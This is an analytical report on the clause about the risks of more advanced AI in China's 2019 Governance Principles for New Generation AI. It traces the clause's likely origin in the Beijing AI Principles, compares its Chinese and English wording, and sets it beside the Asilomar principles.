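# The clause on more advanced AI in China's 2019 AI governance principles: origin, wording and later influence

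## The 2019 principles and the committee that wrote them

The Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence are eight short principles on how to develop and manage AI. An expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published them on 17 June 2019, with the subtitle "Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Most of their subjects, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, also appear in the many AI ethics codes that governments, companies and universities issued in the late 2010s. In the last sentence of the eighth principle, the committee calls for continuing research and foresight on the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future, which is less common in such codes. This report refers to that sentence as "the clause". The document has no legal force, but the committee was well connected, and both facts affect how much importance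 to give the clause.

### The plan of 2017

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The State Council had already stressed investment in AI research and industry in its 2015 guidelines for "Internet+", a programme to bring the internet into every part of the economy, according to *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The 2017 plan was far more ambitious and set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan.

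Each date also had a target for law and ethics. In *Full Translation*, the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control AI safety. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators choose one or print both.) By 2030 that system was to be fuller.

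The plan's chapter on "guarantee measures" sets out the work this would take. On law and ethics, it calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing accountability, a code of conduct for AI product designers, and solutions for emergencies. On safety, it calls for an early-warning mechanism, systematic test methods, and supervision of both the design and the use of AI. It also calls for forecasting of the technology and more "prospective prevention", so foresight was already part of Chinese AI policy two years before the clause. But the plan deals mostly with social dangers, and directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

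The translation of the plan does not use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence or loss of control, which come from the debate about more powerful AI. AGI means AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The plan does mention machines that outdo people, but as a goal. It calls for "superhuman sensing" and for combined human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

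Two phrases in the plan leave a little room for doubt. A list of research topics includes "common AI data models", where "common" may stand for *tongyong*, the word Chinese writers also use for the "general" in AGI. Even then, the phrase is a topic in basic theory and not a warning. The other phrase is "robot alienation". The plan lists it with safety supervision as a major problem for international study but does not define it. It may refer to robots that depart from their makers' purposes. If so, it is the closest the plan comes to the concern behind the clause.

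### The Governance Committee

The plan made a new Promotion Office in the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying it out. Murphy reports in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* that the office began work at a meeting in November 2017, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. At the same meeting, the ministry announced a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee to advise on major AI projects.

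The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, or Governance Committee, came later. According to the committee's Chinese release, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Promotion Office set it up to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and to promote global AI governance.

Sources disagree by a month about when the committee was formed. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019), the English version that the Washington think tank published on the day of the release, gives March and attributes the date to the committee's chair. Both may be right, since the Promotion Office held its yearly work conference on 15 February and could have decided on the committee around then and assembled the members in March. This is a guess, because Murphy, who records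 the conference, does not connect it with the new committee, so "early 2019" is the safe date.

On 11 March the science minister, Wang Zhigang, told reporters that China's AI development had run ahead of moral and legal progress, both at home and abroad (Xia, *Tech minister*, 2019). In May he said that the committee was drafting principles.

New America lists seven members, counting the chair:

| Member | Affiliation in 2019 |
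|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Tsinghua University, dean of Schwarzman College |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Zhou Bowen | JD.com, an e-commerce company |
| Yin Qi | Megvii, a facial recognition company |

Five of the seven members came from universities and the state academy, and the other two came from business. Xue also sat on the plan's other advisory body, the Strategic Advisory Committee.

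The principles were the committee's main task for 2019, and it finished them within about four months. In a brief account of the drafting, the committee's release says that the committee collected suggestions online and consulted various parties, that experts discussed the text repeatedly, and that the result reflected a broad consensus. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist and investor from outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. The release does not say who else commented or what changed between drafts, so it does not show who proposed the clause.

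Committee members and ministry staff presented the document to the press together. In state media reports, their remarks dealt with the AI of the day. Xue spoke of data privacy, machine ethics and safety, and of "deepfakes", videos that AI has altered so well that viewers can hardly tell. Zeng said the world needed a collaborative mechanism to govern AI, and that many AI engineers had no training in judging the long-term social effects of what they made. He also told Liu that Beijing and Shanghai, the first two pilot zones for AI innovation, would show more concrete ways of applying the principles.

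Li Renhan was calmer. In Zhang's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), a China Daily report, he said that "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", and he wanted rules that would "leave room for exploration and growth". None of these reports on the launch mentions the clause on more advanced AI.

### The eight principles

The text opens by addressing everyone involved in AI development, then sets out the principles in a paragraph each. In brief:

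1. Harmony and human-friendliness: AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, and nobody should abuse it.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusion and sharing: AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow regional gaps, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and not lead to monopolies over data or platforms.
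4. Respect for privacy: people have a right to know about and choose the uses of their personal information, and should be able to withdraw permission.
5. Safety and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and by degrees open to audit and tracing.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should obey laws and ethical norms, accept accountability, and tell people about possible risks.
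7. Openness and collaboration: disciplines and countries should work together towards an international framework, with respect for each country's own approach.
8. Agile governance: those in charge should find and resolve risks promptly, keep improving the rules, and study the risks of more advanced AI in advance.

Agile governance means making rules that can be revised as a technology develops. China Daily described it as timely regulation that keeps up with AI. The clause fits this principle well enough, since rule-makers need some idea of where a technology is going to keep pace with it. The committee could also have put the clause under the fifth principle, which deals with control. That principle is about making systems more dependable and easier to inspect, and it does not cover future systems that might be harder to control than present ones.

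Some of the English wording can mislead. New America's translation of the first principle includes the phrase "respecting human rights". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, warns that the phrase does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The Chinese text supports this reading, since it uses *renlei quanyi*, roughly "the rights and interests of humankind", rather than *renquan*, the ordinary term for human rights.

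### Legal standing

The Governance Principles are soft law, meaning official or semi-official rules that guide conduct without legal force. They set out what the parties "should" do, but provide no penalties and name no agency to enforce them. The committee signed them, not the ministry or the State Council.

Some descriptions make the document sound more official than it was. The entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the label "enacted by the Chinese central government", although the summary on the same page calls the principles "aspirational". CGTN went further and described the committee itself as the AI branch of the Chinese government. Readers who take these labels literally will mistake the clause for a state commitment.

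The seven experts' text had official approval, although the clause placed no duty on anyone in particular. A government office had created the committee, and officials soon cited its work as their own. In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's achievements and said that they showed China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's report *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019). In May 2020 the State Council's website, Gov.cn, presented both as national steps in AI ethics. About two years after the release, MERICS called the principles the "most official formulation" of China's approach to AI ethics up to that point.

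### Principles and incentives

MERICS also makes the main case against taking such documents at face value. It finds a large gap in China between broad ethical principles and the laws, standards and company procedures that would put them into practice. Other countries have this gap too, but MERICS thinks it is especially wide in China because the Communist Party relies on AI for surveillance and political control. The government regulates AI companies, supports them and is often a major customer. Companies that sell to the police have little reason to push for limits on police purchases.

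Yin Qi, an executive at Megvii, was a member of the committee that wrote the principles. Megvii had published its own ethical principles and announced an AI ethics committee to oversee them, but one person listed as a member of the ethics committee said he had never joined. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. According to MERICS, real ethical concern exists alongside such uses, and the leadership sees no contradiction because it ranks stability above individual rights.

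This objection is strongest against the principles on fairness and privacy, where following the text would reduce companies' sales and deprive the state of some of its tools. It has less force against the clause, because in 2019 a call to study the risks of future AI probably didn't threaten anyone's product or any ministry's programme. The clause's presence is therefore better evidence that the committee knew of the problem than that anyone in power was prepared to give something up over it.

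Defenders of the principles can answer that they were meant to guide later rules. Experts at the launch described the document as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, and Li Renhan wanted AI experts to work with legislators on timely rules. Huang Tiejun and two co-authors took up the technical side in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). They argue that engineers should turn ethical principles into software specifications and test AI models against them, and they expect regulations and standards to follow at every level from companies to international bodies. Their article also touches on AGI safety research, including the idea of giving a system rewards that bring its goals into line with people's, so at least one committee member knew something of that field within a year of the release.

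Later documents give this answer some support. In 2021 the committee followed up the principles with a more detailed set of Ethical Norms. In May 2026, China Daily (2026) reported on an AI ethics and safety guideline that includes "agile co-governance" among its principles. That guideline came from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, not the committee that wrote the 2019 text. But a shared phrase is weak evidence of influence, and the guideline is only a reference document.

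## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 as the likely source

The closest known forerunner of the clause is the last of the fifteen Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and partner institutions released on 25 May 2019. The Governance Principles followed 23 days later. Zeng Yi led the drafting of the Beijing text and also sat on the Governance Committee. The two sentences are so alike that one was probably adapted from the other, or both from the same earlier draft, though no known drafting record or drafter's account confirms this.

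### Advanced AI in Chinese debate before 2019

In autumn 2018, Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles the legislature's business between its yearly sessions. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, distinguished specialised AI, which does a single well-defined task, from general AI, which would have the range of a human brain. Specialised systems had already beaten people at Go and some kinds of image recognition, but Tan said that general AI still had "a long way to go" and that existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

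Tan took general AI seriously as a goal. He called the move towards it an "inevitable trend" and mentioned the work of DeepMind and Microsoft. But he also wanted to rid the public of its "panic towards AI". One of the misconceptions he thought would hold back AI's development was the belief that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans.

He worried about more immediate dangers, such as loss of privacy, biased systems and the unclear legal status of robots. He told the legislators that China lagged in law and risk management, and he urged the country to plan ahead by studying AI's effects on national security, jobs and ethics. He mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles, a code that researchers had signed, as an example of foreign work on rules, but he did not discuss its provisions on superintelligence. So Chinese legislators heard about more advanced AI and the need to study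 risks early as separate subjects.

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (December 2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu collected 27 sets of AI principles from around the world: 13 from academic and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from companies. They searched these texts for keywords on ten topics, using a program that measures how closely words are related to include words of similar meaning. One topic was "AGI/ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which most of the 27 sets did not address.

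The three researchers regarded this as a gap. They recommended "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" so that people could prepare for potential risks. They also wanted future principles to aim at harmony between humans and AI, and to consider both as "cognitive living systems". The Harmonious AI Principles of 2018, from Zeng's own institute, were an early attempt at this and covered eight of the survey's ten topics, though without much detail.

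A research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology supported this work through a project on the social ethics of AI. So a few months before the ministry set up the Governance Committee with Zeng as a member, it was helping to fund research that recommended planning for AGI. This does not mean that officials read the recommendation or agreed with it.

Like Zeng, Tse (2019) raised the subject in Chinese, in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, a set of bilingual slides presented in January 2019 at a conference on beneficial AGI in Asilomar, California. Tse argued that AGI was a serious possibility in the coming decades and carried significant risks, and included a Chinese translation of a warning about a competitive race in the late stages of AGI development. The committee's members therefore had Chinese terms for these risks available by the time they began their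 work.

### The Beijing text

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry, published the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* with the endorsement of Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The technology news site TechNode also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers.

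Some sources date the release to 28 May. The German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* gives that date in its reprint of the text, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), the survey Huang Tiejun wrote with two colleagues, gives the same date for the academy's web version in its reference list. The academy probably presented the principles on 25 May and put them online three days later.

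Seven of the principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Much of the content covers conventional topics such as informed consent, fairness and control of risks. The governance principles include a call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The final one, "Long-term Planning", encourages steady research into the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also calls for considering "strategic designs" so that AI will always benefit society and nature.

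Augmented intelligence looks out of place in this list because the term usually means technology that helps people think, but Zeng uses it more ambitiously. Zeng's November 2020 slides for the German Ethics Council, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, put augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence together under the heading "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", a state that machines might reach by becoming more human and humans by becoming more mechanical. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the institute that hosts the Beijing principles, likewise presents AI and augmented intelligence as ways to create intelligent life that may exceed human ability. In the May principle, the term probably refers to enhanced humans whose abilities could pose their own risks.

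The long-term principle attracted some attention at the time. TechNode thought the Beijing text had more substance than the principles the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had issued the same week, partly because the Beijing text acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But the site criticised the lack of concrete steps and found the document hard to take seriously given how China was using AI for surveillance.

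### The two sentences side by side

| Element | Beijing principle, May 2019 | The clause, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "Continuous research" | Continuing research, plus foresight (*yupan*, judging in advance) |
| Subject | "potential risks" | Potential risks (*qianzai fengxian*) |
| Kind of AI | Augmented Intelligence, AGI and Superintelligence | "More advanced" AI of the future |
| Further measure | "Strategic designs" | None |
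| Aim | To ensure that AI will "always be beneficial" | To ensure that AI always develops in a beneficial direction |
| Who benefits | "society and nature" | Humankind (*renlei*) |

The June column follows the Chinese text of the Governance Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会), and the May column follows the academy's own English version. The table therefore shows that the ideas and their order match, but not that the Chinese words do. English translations of both texts can also exaggerate the likeness. New America translates the end of the clause as "beneficial to society", almost the same words as in the Beijing principle, although the Chinese refers to humankind.

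Even with that correction, the two sentences have the same structure. Each begins with continuing research on potential risks, applies it to AI beyond today's systems, and ends with the aim of ensuring that AI is always beneficial. Research alone cannot ensure this. The Beijing principle at least includes strategic design as a step between research and that outcome, while the clause includes only research and foresight.

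Foresight is the only element unique to the June sentence, but in December 2018 Zeng and his colleagues had already written about preparing for potential risks in advance. The State Council's 2017 plan also called for forecasting, so the addition could have come from either source or from another committee member.

### The case for borrowing

Zeng's survey shows that most AI codes did not deal with AGI or superintelligence at all. Yet two Chinese documents issued within a month of each other called for research on the potential risks of future AI, and one person was involved in both. This similarity is much less likely to be a coincidence than a similar sentence about privacy would be, since almost every AI code of the period had one.

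The rest of the two documents also has parallels. Both warn against monopolies over data and platforms. The Beijing text calls for ways to revoke consent to data use, and the fourth Governance Principle calls for ways to withdraw permission. Both documents also call for cooperation across disciplines, fields and regions. Any one of these parallels could reflect common practice, but together they suggest that the June text's drafters knew the May text or an early version of it.

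The order of the last three Beijing principles may also explain why the clause appears under agile governance. They ask people first to adapt rules to the state of AI, then to apply principles through the "whole life cycle" of the technology, and last to plan for the long term. The eighth Governance Principle covers the same matters in roughly the same order. It begins with respect for the way AI develops and better management, moves to principles for the whole life cycle of products and services, and ends with the risks of more advanced AI. If the committee condensed the end of the Beijing text into one paragraph, the clause would fall where it does.

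Zeng is the strongest personal link. At the launch in June, he spoke to China Daily of "the principles we issued today", and according to the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, he also discussed them on the CGTN programme *The Point*, so he was clearly more than a nominal member of the committee. Huang Tiejun, a weaker link, sat on the committee and later surveyed both documents with two colleagues, but there is no evidence that he helped to word the long-term principle. Xue Lan, the committee's chair, came from Tsinghua, one of the universities that endorsed the Beijing text.

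The ministry had ties to both documents. TechNode judged that it had "very likely" approved the Beijing principles before publication, but cited only the ministry's support for the academy as evidence. The ministry and the academy were certainly on friendly terms by October 2019, when vice-minister Li Meng praised the Governance Principles at the academy's annual conference, as Huanqiu reported.

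### Other explanations

The dates do not show which text came first. According to New America, the science minister said in May that the committee was already drafting its principles, so work on the two texts overlapped. Zeng could have taken one draft sentence to both groups. Or the committee may have written its general version first, and the academy, which had more freedom, may have added the names of particular kinds of AI.

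Zeng's 2018 paper makes the second possibility less likely. Its recommendation on AGI already included long-term planning, strategic design and potential risks, all of which reappear in the Beijing principle. The clause mentions only potential risks. The simplest reading is that the idea passed from Zeng's research to the Beijing text and then, in shorter form, to the committee's. But if Zeng took a private draft to the committee, the published Beijing principle would share an origin with the clause rather than being its source.

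Part of the wording may instead come from official language. In his 2018 lecture, Tan said that China must first ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development", and the introduction to the Governance Principles calls for the same three qualities. In autumn 2018, New America reported, Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, led a study session on AI for the Politburo, one of the party's top decision-making bodies. The leadership uses such sessions partly to send signals to lower officials, so a committee under a ministry had good reason to use official vocabulary.

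The first sentence of the eighth principle contains another familiar phrase, a call to respect the natural laws of AI's development. Tan had told legislators much the same thing, that a discipline's healthy growth depends on respecting its natural laws. There is no reason to trace the phrase to Zeng.

Stock language could explain the verb "ensure", the general concern with risk and perhaps, through the 2017 plan, the added foresight. It explains the attention to future, more advanced AI less well, because the plan dealt mostly with social dangers and Tan dismissed the more dramatic fears. It also does not explain why the clause ends, like the Beijing principle, with AI that is always beneficial. A mixed origin fits the evidence best, with the idea and the outline of the sentence coming from Zeng's circle and some of the words from official usage. Both sentences may also owe something to the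 Asilomar AI Principles, which Zeng and his colleagues had included in their survey.

### Why the named kinds of AI disappeared

No drafter is known to have explained why the committee wrote "more advanced" AI in place of the three terms. In his 2020 slides, Zeng showed the May and June documents together and classed both under "AI for Sustainable Development". His example of agile governance was the use of AI against COVID-19. He put AGI and superintelligence on a separate slide about the distant future and did not comment on their absence from the June text. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) introduce the two documents one after the other, as separate efforts.

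The terms were not taboo, so a ban on them is unlikely to explain their removal. Tan had discussed general AI in front of the legislature, and an academy with ministry backing had just published a text containing all three terms. Huang later co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), which warns that people may face major risks in an age of AGI, including uncontrollable autonomous consciousness in machines.

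Disagreement among the members is a more plausible explanation. Li Renhan, who thought AI was less uncontrollable and mystical than some people believed, might have objected to mentioning superintelligence in a national document. "More advanced AI" let him and Zeng accept the same sentence without agreeing on what kind of AI would come or when.

The state's ambitions may also have influenced the wording. In its opening pages, the 2017 plan lists augmented intelligence that combines humans and machines among the priorities of AI development. A committee helping to carry out that plan would have found it awkward to list the same term among future risks. Tan also wanted Chinese science to achieve general AI. The broader phrase avoided suggesting that a research goal was itself a danger, and it suited a text that had to fit into eight short paragraphs.

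## What the clause says in Chinese and in English

The general phrase that took the place of AGI and superintelligence is harder to translate than it looks, and the two main English versions of the clause give different ideas of the AI it covers. The Chinese document, signed 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (the Governance Committee's Chinese name), ends with this sentence:

对未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险持续开展研究和预判，确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展。

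A stiff but literal translation is "Into future, more advanced AI's potential risks, continuously carry out research and advance judgement; ensure AI always develops in a humankind-benefiting direction."

China Daily published an English version of the principles on the day of their release, and the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted it. This version is the closest thing to an official translation because the newspaper put the committee's name at the top of the text. The other version, *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), comes from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. New America published it the same day.

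| Chinese | Literal meaning | China Daily | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 未来更高级人工智能 | future, more advanced AI | "higher level of AI in the future" | "increasingly advanced AI" |
| 潜在风险 | latent or potential risks | "potential risks" | "potential future risks" |
| 持续开展研究和预判 | continuously carry out research and advance judgement | "Continuous research and foresight" | "Continue to research and anticipate" |
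| 确保…始终 | ensure … always | "ensure that AI will always" | "ensure that AI always" |
| 朝着有利于人类的方向发展 | develops in a direction that benefits humankind | "be beneficial for human society" | "moves in a direction that is beneficial to society" |

### A later level or a steady trend

The Chinese adjective *gaoji*, "advanced", joins the characters for "high" and "level", so "higher level of AI" translates it almost character by character. In English, that phrase suggests a distinct stage beyond today's AI, so readers may look for a particular kind of system that needs separate study. "Increasingly advanced AI" suggests that AI improves year by year and the risks grow with it, which gives readers no reason to expect a separate kind of system.

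The Chinese supports China Daily on the main point. The word for "future", *weilai*, comes directly before "more advanced AI" and describes the AI, while DigiChina attaches it to the risks. Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "increasingly" either. The drafters used words for gradual change in the fifth principle, where AI systems should "continuously" (*buduan*) become more transparent and "step by step" (*zhubu*) become open to audit, but they used neither word about the AI in the clause.

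The clause describes future AI only as *geng* ("more") advanced, without stating what it is more advanced than, presumably the AI of 2019. It does not use the word "stage", although the document's first sentence announces that AI has entered a new one. "More advanced AI of the future" is therefore the closest English translation. It refers to AI that did not yet exist in 2019, without suggesting how far off that AI was or whether it would arrive suddenly.

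DigiChina's wording has spread despite its inaccuracy on this point. The AGORA database reprints the translation in full, so people who look up the principles there read the gradual version.

### What the verbs ask for

*Qianzai*, the word for "potential", has a sense of lying hidden. Earlier in the eighth principle, the committee asked people to promptly find and resolve the risks that AI development "may give rise to". It asked them to research and judge the risks of more advanced AI in advance, but did not ask them to resolve these.

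This is reasonable, because nobody can fix a fault in a system that doesn't exist yet. But it also means that a series of research reports could satisfy the first half of the clause, even if no one acted on them. The distinction is hard to see in English. China Daily translates the first group as "possible problems", so "risks" appears only in the clause. DigiChina keeps "risks" in both places but leaves out "promptly".

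*Yupan*, which the table gives as "advance judgement", is a more active word than the translations "foresight" and "anticipate" suggest. Sports commentators use it for a goalkeeper who reads a shot early. A forecast (*yuce*) is a statement of what will probably happen, while *yupan* also involves assessing the situation, usually so that someone can respond.

In the second half of the sentence, *shizhong* means "always" in the sense of "from beginning to end". The committee seems to have assumed that AI was already developing in a good direction and to have wanted to keep it there. The Chinese sentence ends with *fazhan*, "develop", so it is about the direction of development. DigiChina's translation keeps this meaning, but China Daily's replaces the direction with a result, that AI "will always be beneficial".

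China Daily also makes the clause sound firmer. In its version, research and foresight "are required to ensure" the good result. The Chinese gives two instructions side by side, to research the risks and to ensure the direction, without stating how they are connected. "Required" is also a strong word for a document that mostly lists things people "should" do. In the Chinese, the usual word for "should", *ying*, appears in each of the first six principles but not in the seventh or eighth. The duty to follow those two comes only from the introduction, which states that everyone involved in AI development should observe all eight.

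### Humankind or society

The Chinese text quoted above, from a copy at Sun Yat-sen University, ends with benefit to *renlei* (humankind). DigiChina's English version has "society" here, and China Daily's has "human society".

DigiChina's translators may have made a slip, but they wrote "human" or "humanity" all seven other times *renlei* occurs in the principles and their introduction. If their Chinese source ended with *shehui*, "society", their translation was consistent throughout. China Daily's "human society" would fit such a source too. The two English versions differ in so many phrases that neither looks like a copy of the other, yet both include "society", which is missing from the end of the university's text. That text is a reprint, with page numbers from 294 to 296, so an editor could have introduced a change.

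A second Chinese version seems more likely than not, but no Chinese copy ending in "society" has been found, and the translations could also explain the difference. China Daily's version is a free translation throughout, and "human society" could be a loose rendering of *renlei*. DigiChina's translators had already dropped "promptly" from the same principle, so they may just have been less careful near the end. The ministry's original posting would be the text to check.

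The choice between "humankind" and "society" affects the tone of the clause more than its content. "Humankind" suits a danger to the whole species, while "society" brings to mind jobs, ethics and public order, the main worries of the State Council's 2017 plan. If "society" was the original ending, the clause was also slightly closer to the Beijing principle, which ends with benefit to society and nature. But official writers end this formula in different ways. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's 2023 statement on international AI governance, ends it with the progress of human civilisation, so the noun alone is weak evidence of which risks the committee had in mind.

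### Additions in the English text

China Daily's version of the eighth principle refers to "high vigilance", "adaptive and inclusive" governance and the involvement of multiple stakeholders, none of which has a counterpart in the Chinese. It also replaces "orderly" development with "healthy" development. In the introduction, the English replaces a general reference to economic, social and ecological sustainability with one to the United Nations' sustainable development goals.

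Most of these changes bring the text closer to the language of international organisations, and whoever prepared the English version probably had foreign readers in mind. The changes also move the clause to the end of a paragraph about vigilance, where it sounds more like a warning than it does in Chinese, where it follows a list of improvements to technology, management and governance.

The English version of the clause may have been modelled on the English version of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's long-term planning principle. Both begin with "Continuous research" and contain the words "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial". A translator working only from the Chinese would have had to deal with the "direction" in which AI "develops", but neither word appears in the China Daily sentence. More likely, the translator knew the Beijing text and reused its phrasing, or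 had worked on both. This strengthens the link between the two documents, but it doesn't show which Chinese sentence was drafted first.

### Future risk under agile governance

Under the eighth principle, people are to find and resolve risks "at the same time as" (*tongshi*) they promote innovative and orderly development. Development is the main activity, and governance accompanies it. Because the clause belongs to this principle, the risk of more advanced AI is to be watched while development continues. A precautionary rule would instead require developers to show that a new kind of system was safe before they built it.

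Placing the clause under agile governance has one advantage. The authorities expect to revise their rules under that principle, so research on future AI can inform the revisions. If researchers found a serious danger, officials could tighten the rules, and the principle does not limit how strict they can be. But this works only if the research is ready before the AI is and someone with authority acts on it.

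In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that the prevailing model of risk governance would largely fail to stop the risks of future AI from growing. Wang's examples included ethical constraints that do not hold, companies that fail to regulate themselves, and the belief that no area of innovation should be off limits. Wang wanted scholars to make AI risk a separate research field. The clause would support such a field, but it does not address Wang's other complaint, that knowing about a risk may not be enough to restrain anyone.

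The fifth principle, on dependable AI systems, also calls for the ability to assess and control their safety. That ability would be useful for future systems too, but the committee did not connect it to the clause on more advanced AI in the eighth principle. That clause treats the risks of more advanced AI as a topic for research. If the committee had put it under the fifth principle, making such AI controllable would have been a goal for its developers.

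### What the committee left out

The clause is less specific than some other parts of the document. The privacy principle names theft, tampering and leaks of personal data. The sixth principle calls for clear responsibilities for developers, users and the people AI affects, and the seventh lists the institutions that should cooperate, from government departments to schools and companies. The clause doesn't name an institution to do the research, anyone to receive the results, or a particular harm. The word "controllable" appears in the introduction and the fifth principle, but the clause doesn't mention AI that escapes control.

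The clause also provides no funding and sets no limit on development. The committee opposed abuse, illegal uses of data and other crime, all of which concern what people do with AI. None of the eight principles rules out building a particular kind of system.

Some of these gaps are normal for soft law. None of the eight principles comes with a budget, for example, and a short statement of values is unlikely to include one. The lack of a trigger is more serious, because the clause doesn't fix what "more advanced" is measured against. If it means more advanced than the AI of 2019, systems that appeared within a few years already counted, and the time for judging them in advance soon passed. If it means more advanced than whatever AI exists when the clause is read, the AI in question is always in the future, and researchers can go on studying it without anyone having to decide anything. The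 committee offered no test, such as a level of ability or a type of behaviour, for when study should lead to action.

### The narrow and broad readings

On a narrow reading, the clause is about the next generation of AI products. The best evidence is the sentence just before it, in which the committee wants its principles to apply throughout the life cycle of AI "products and services". Any improved product is "more advanced" than the one it replaces. Zhang reported that experts at the launch presented the principles as a guide to the "safe, controllable and responsible use" of AI, which also suggests existing or near-term technology. When the committee rewrote agile governance for its 2021 Ethical Norms, it did not mention more advanced AI.

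On this reading, it is hard to see why the committee needed the clause. The principle already called for finding and resolving risks promptly as AI developed, which would cover each new product. Chinese official documents do contain repetition, so the overlap is not decisive. But the committee also added the word "future" and chose different verbs, and neither change is necessary if the subject is the same.

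On a broad reading, the clause covers AGI and whatever may come after it. The main evidence for this comes from outside the document, in the Beijing principle that names AGI and superintelligence and in the English phrases that the two texts share. Wang's article shows that a Chinese specialist could make the same connection. Its abstract equates the major future risk of AI with the risk of "strong AI" (*qiang rengong zhineng*), a common term for machines with humanlike general intelligence. The article is weaker evidence about the committee, since Wang wrote a year later and was not a member. "Strong AI" is also another term that the committee could have used but did not, which counts against the broad reading.

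The broad reading describes the clause's scope better, because AGI would plainly be a future AI more advanced than those of 2019, and the committee made no exception for it. The clause also covers systems far less advanced than AGI. It is fair to cite it as a request for research that includes AGI, but not as an official Chinese warning about AGI, because the committee did not name AGI or say what danger it might bring.

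## The clause beside the Asilomar AI Principles

When Zeng and his colleagues recommended planning for AGI and superintelligence in 2018, they already had a foreign model. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", concern systems far more advanced than those of the time. Like them, the clause looks ahead to future AI and aims to benefit people, but it is much milder.

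The organisers condensed the views in published reports on AI into a draft list and surveyed the attendees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), small groups revised the draft at the conference, sometimes into several competing versions of one principle. A final survey measured support for each version, and at least 90% of participants supported every principle on the final list. The longer-term principles therefore had broad support among the attendees, although people who attend a conference on beneficial AI are not a random sample of the field. The list has since gathered thousands of signatures, and California endorsed all 23 principles in a resolution, which is in the AGORA database as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

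### The five longer-term principles

The middle column below condenses the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Asilomar principle | Claim or demand | Equivalent in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | Experts disagree, so avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | No such rule, but no upper limit on "more advanced" AI either |
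| 20. Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and needs planning, care and resources to match | Attention to advanced AI, without the scale of change or the resources |
| 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation must match the expected impact of the risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones | Research and foresight on "potential risks" |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself | None |
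| 23. Common good | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation | AI should benefit society (humankind, in one Chinese copy), with no condition on superintelligence |

The Asilomar principle on risks is the closest in subject to the clause, and it is also where the two documents differ most. It names existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its future. The committee wrote only of "potential risks", a term that covers anything from a faulty product to extinction.

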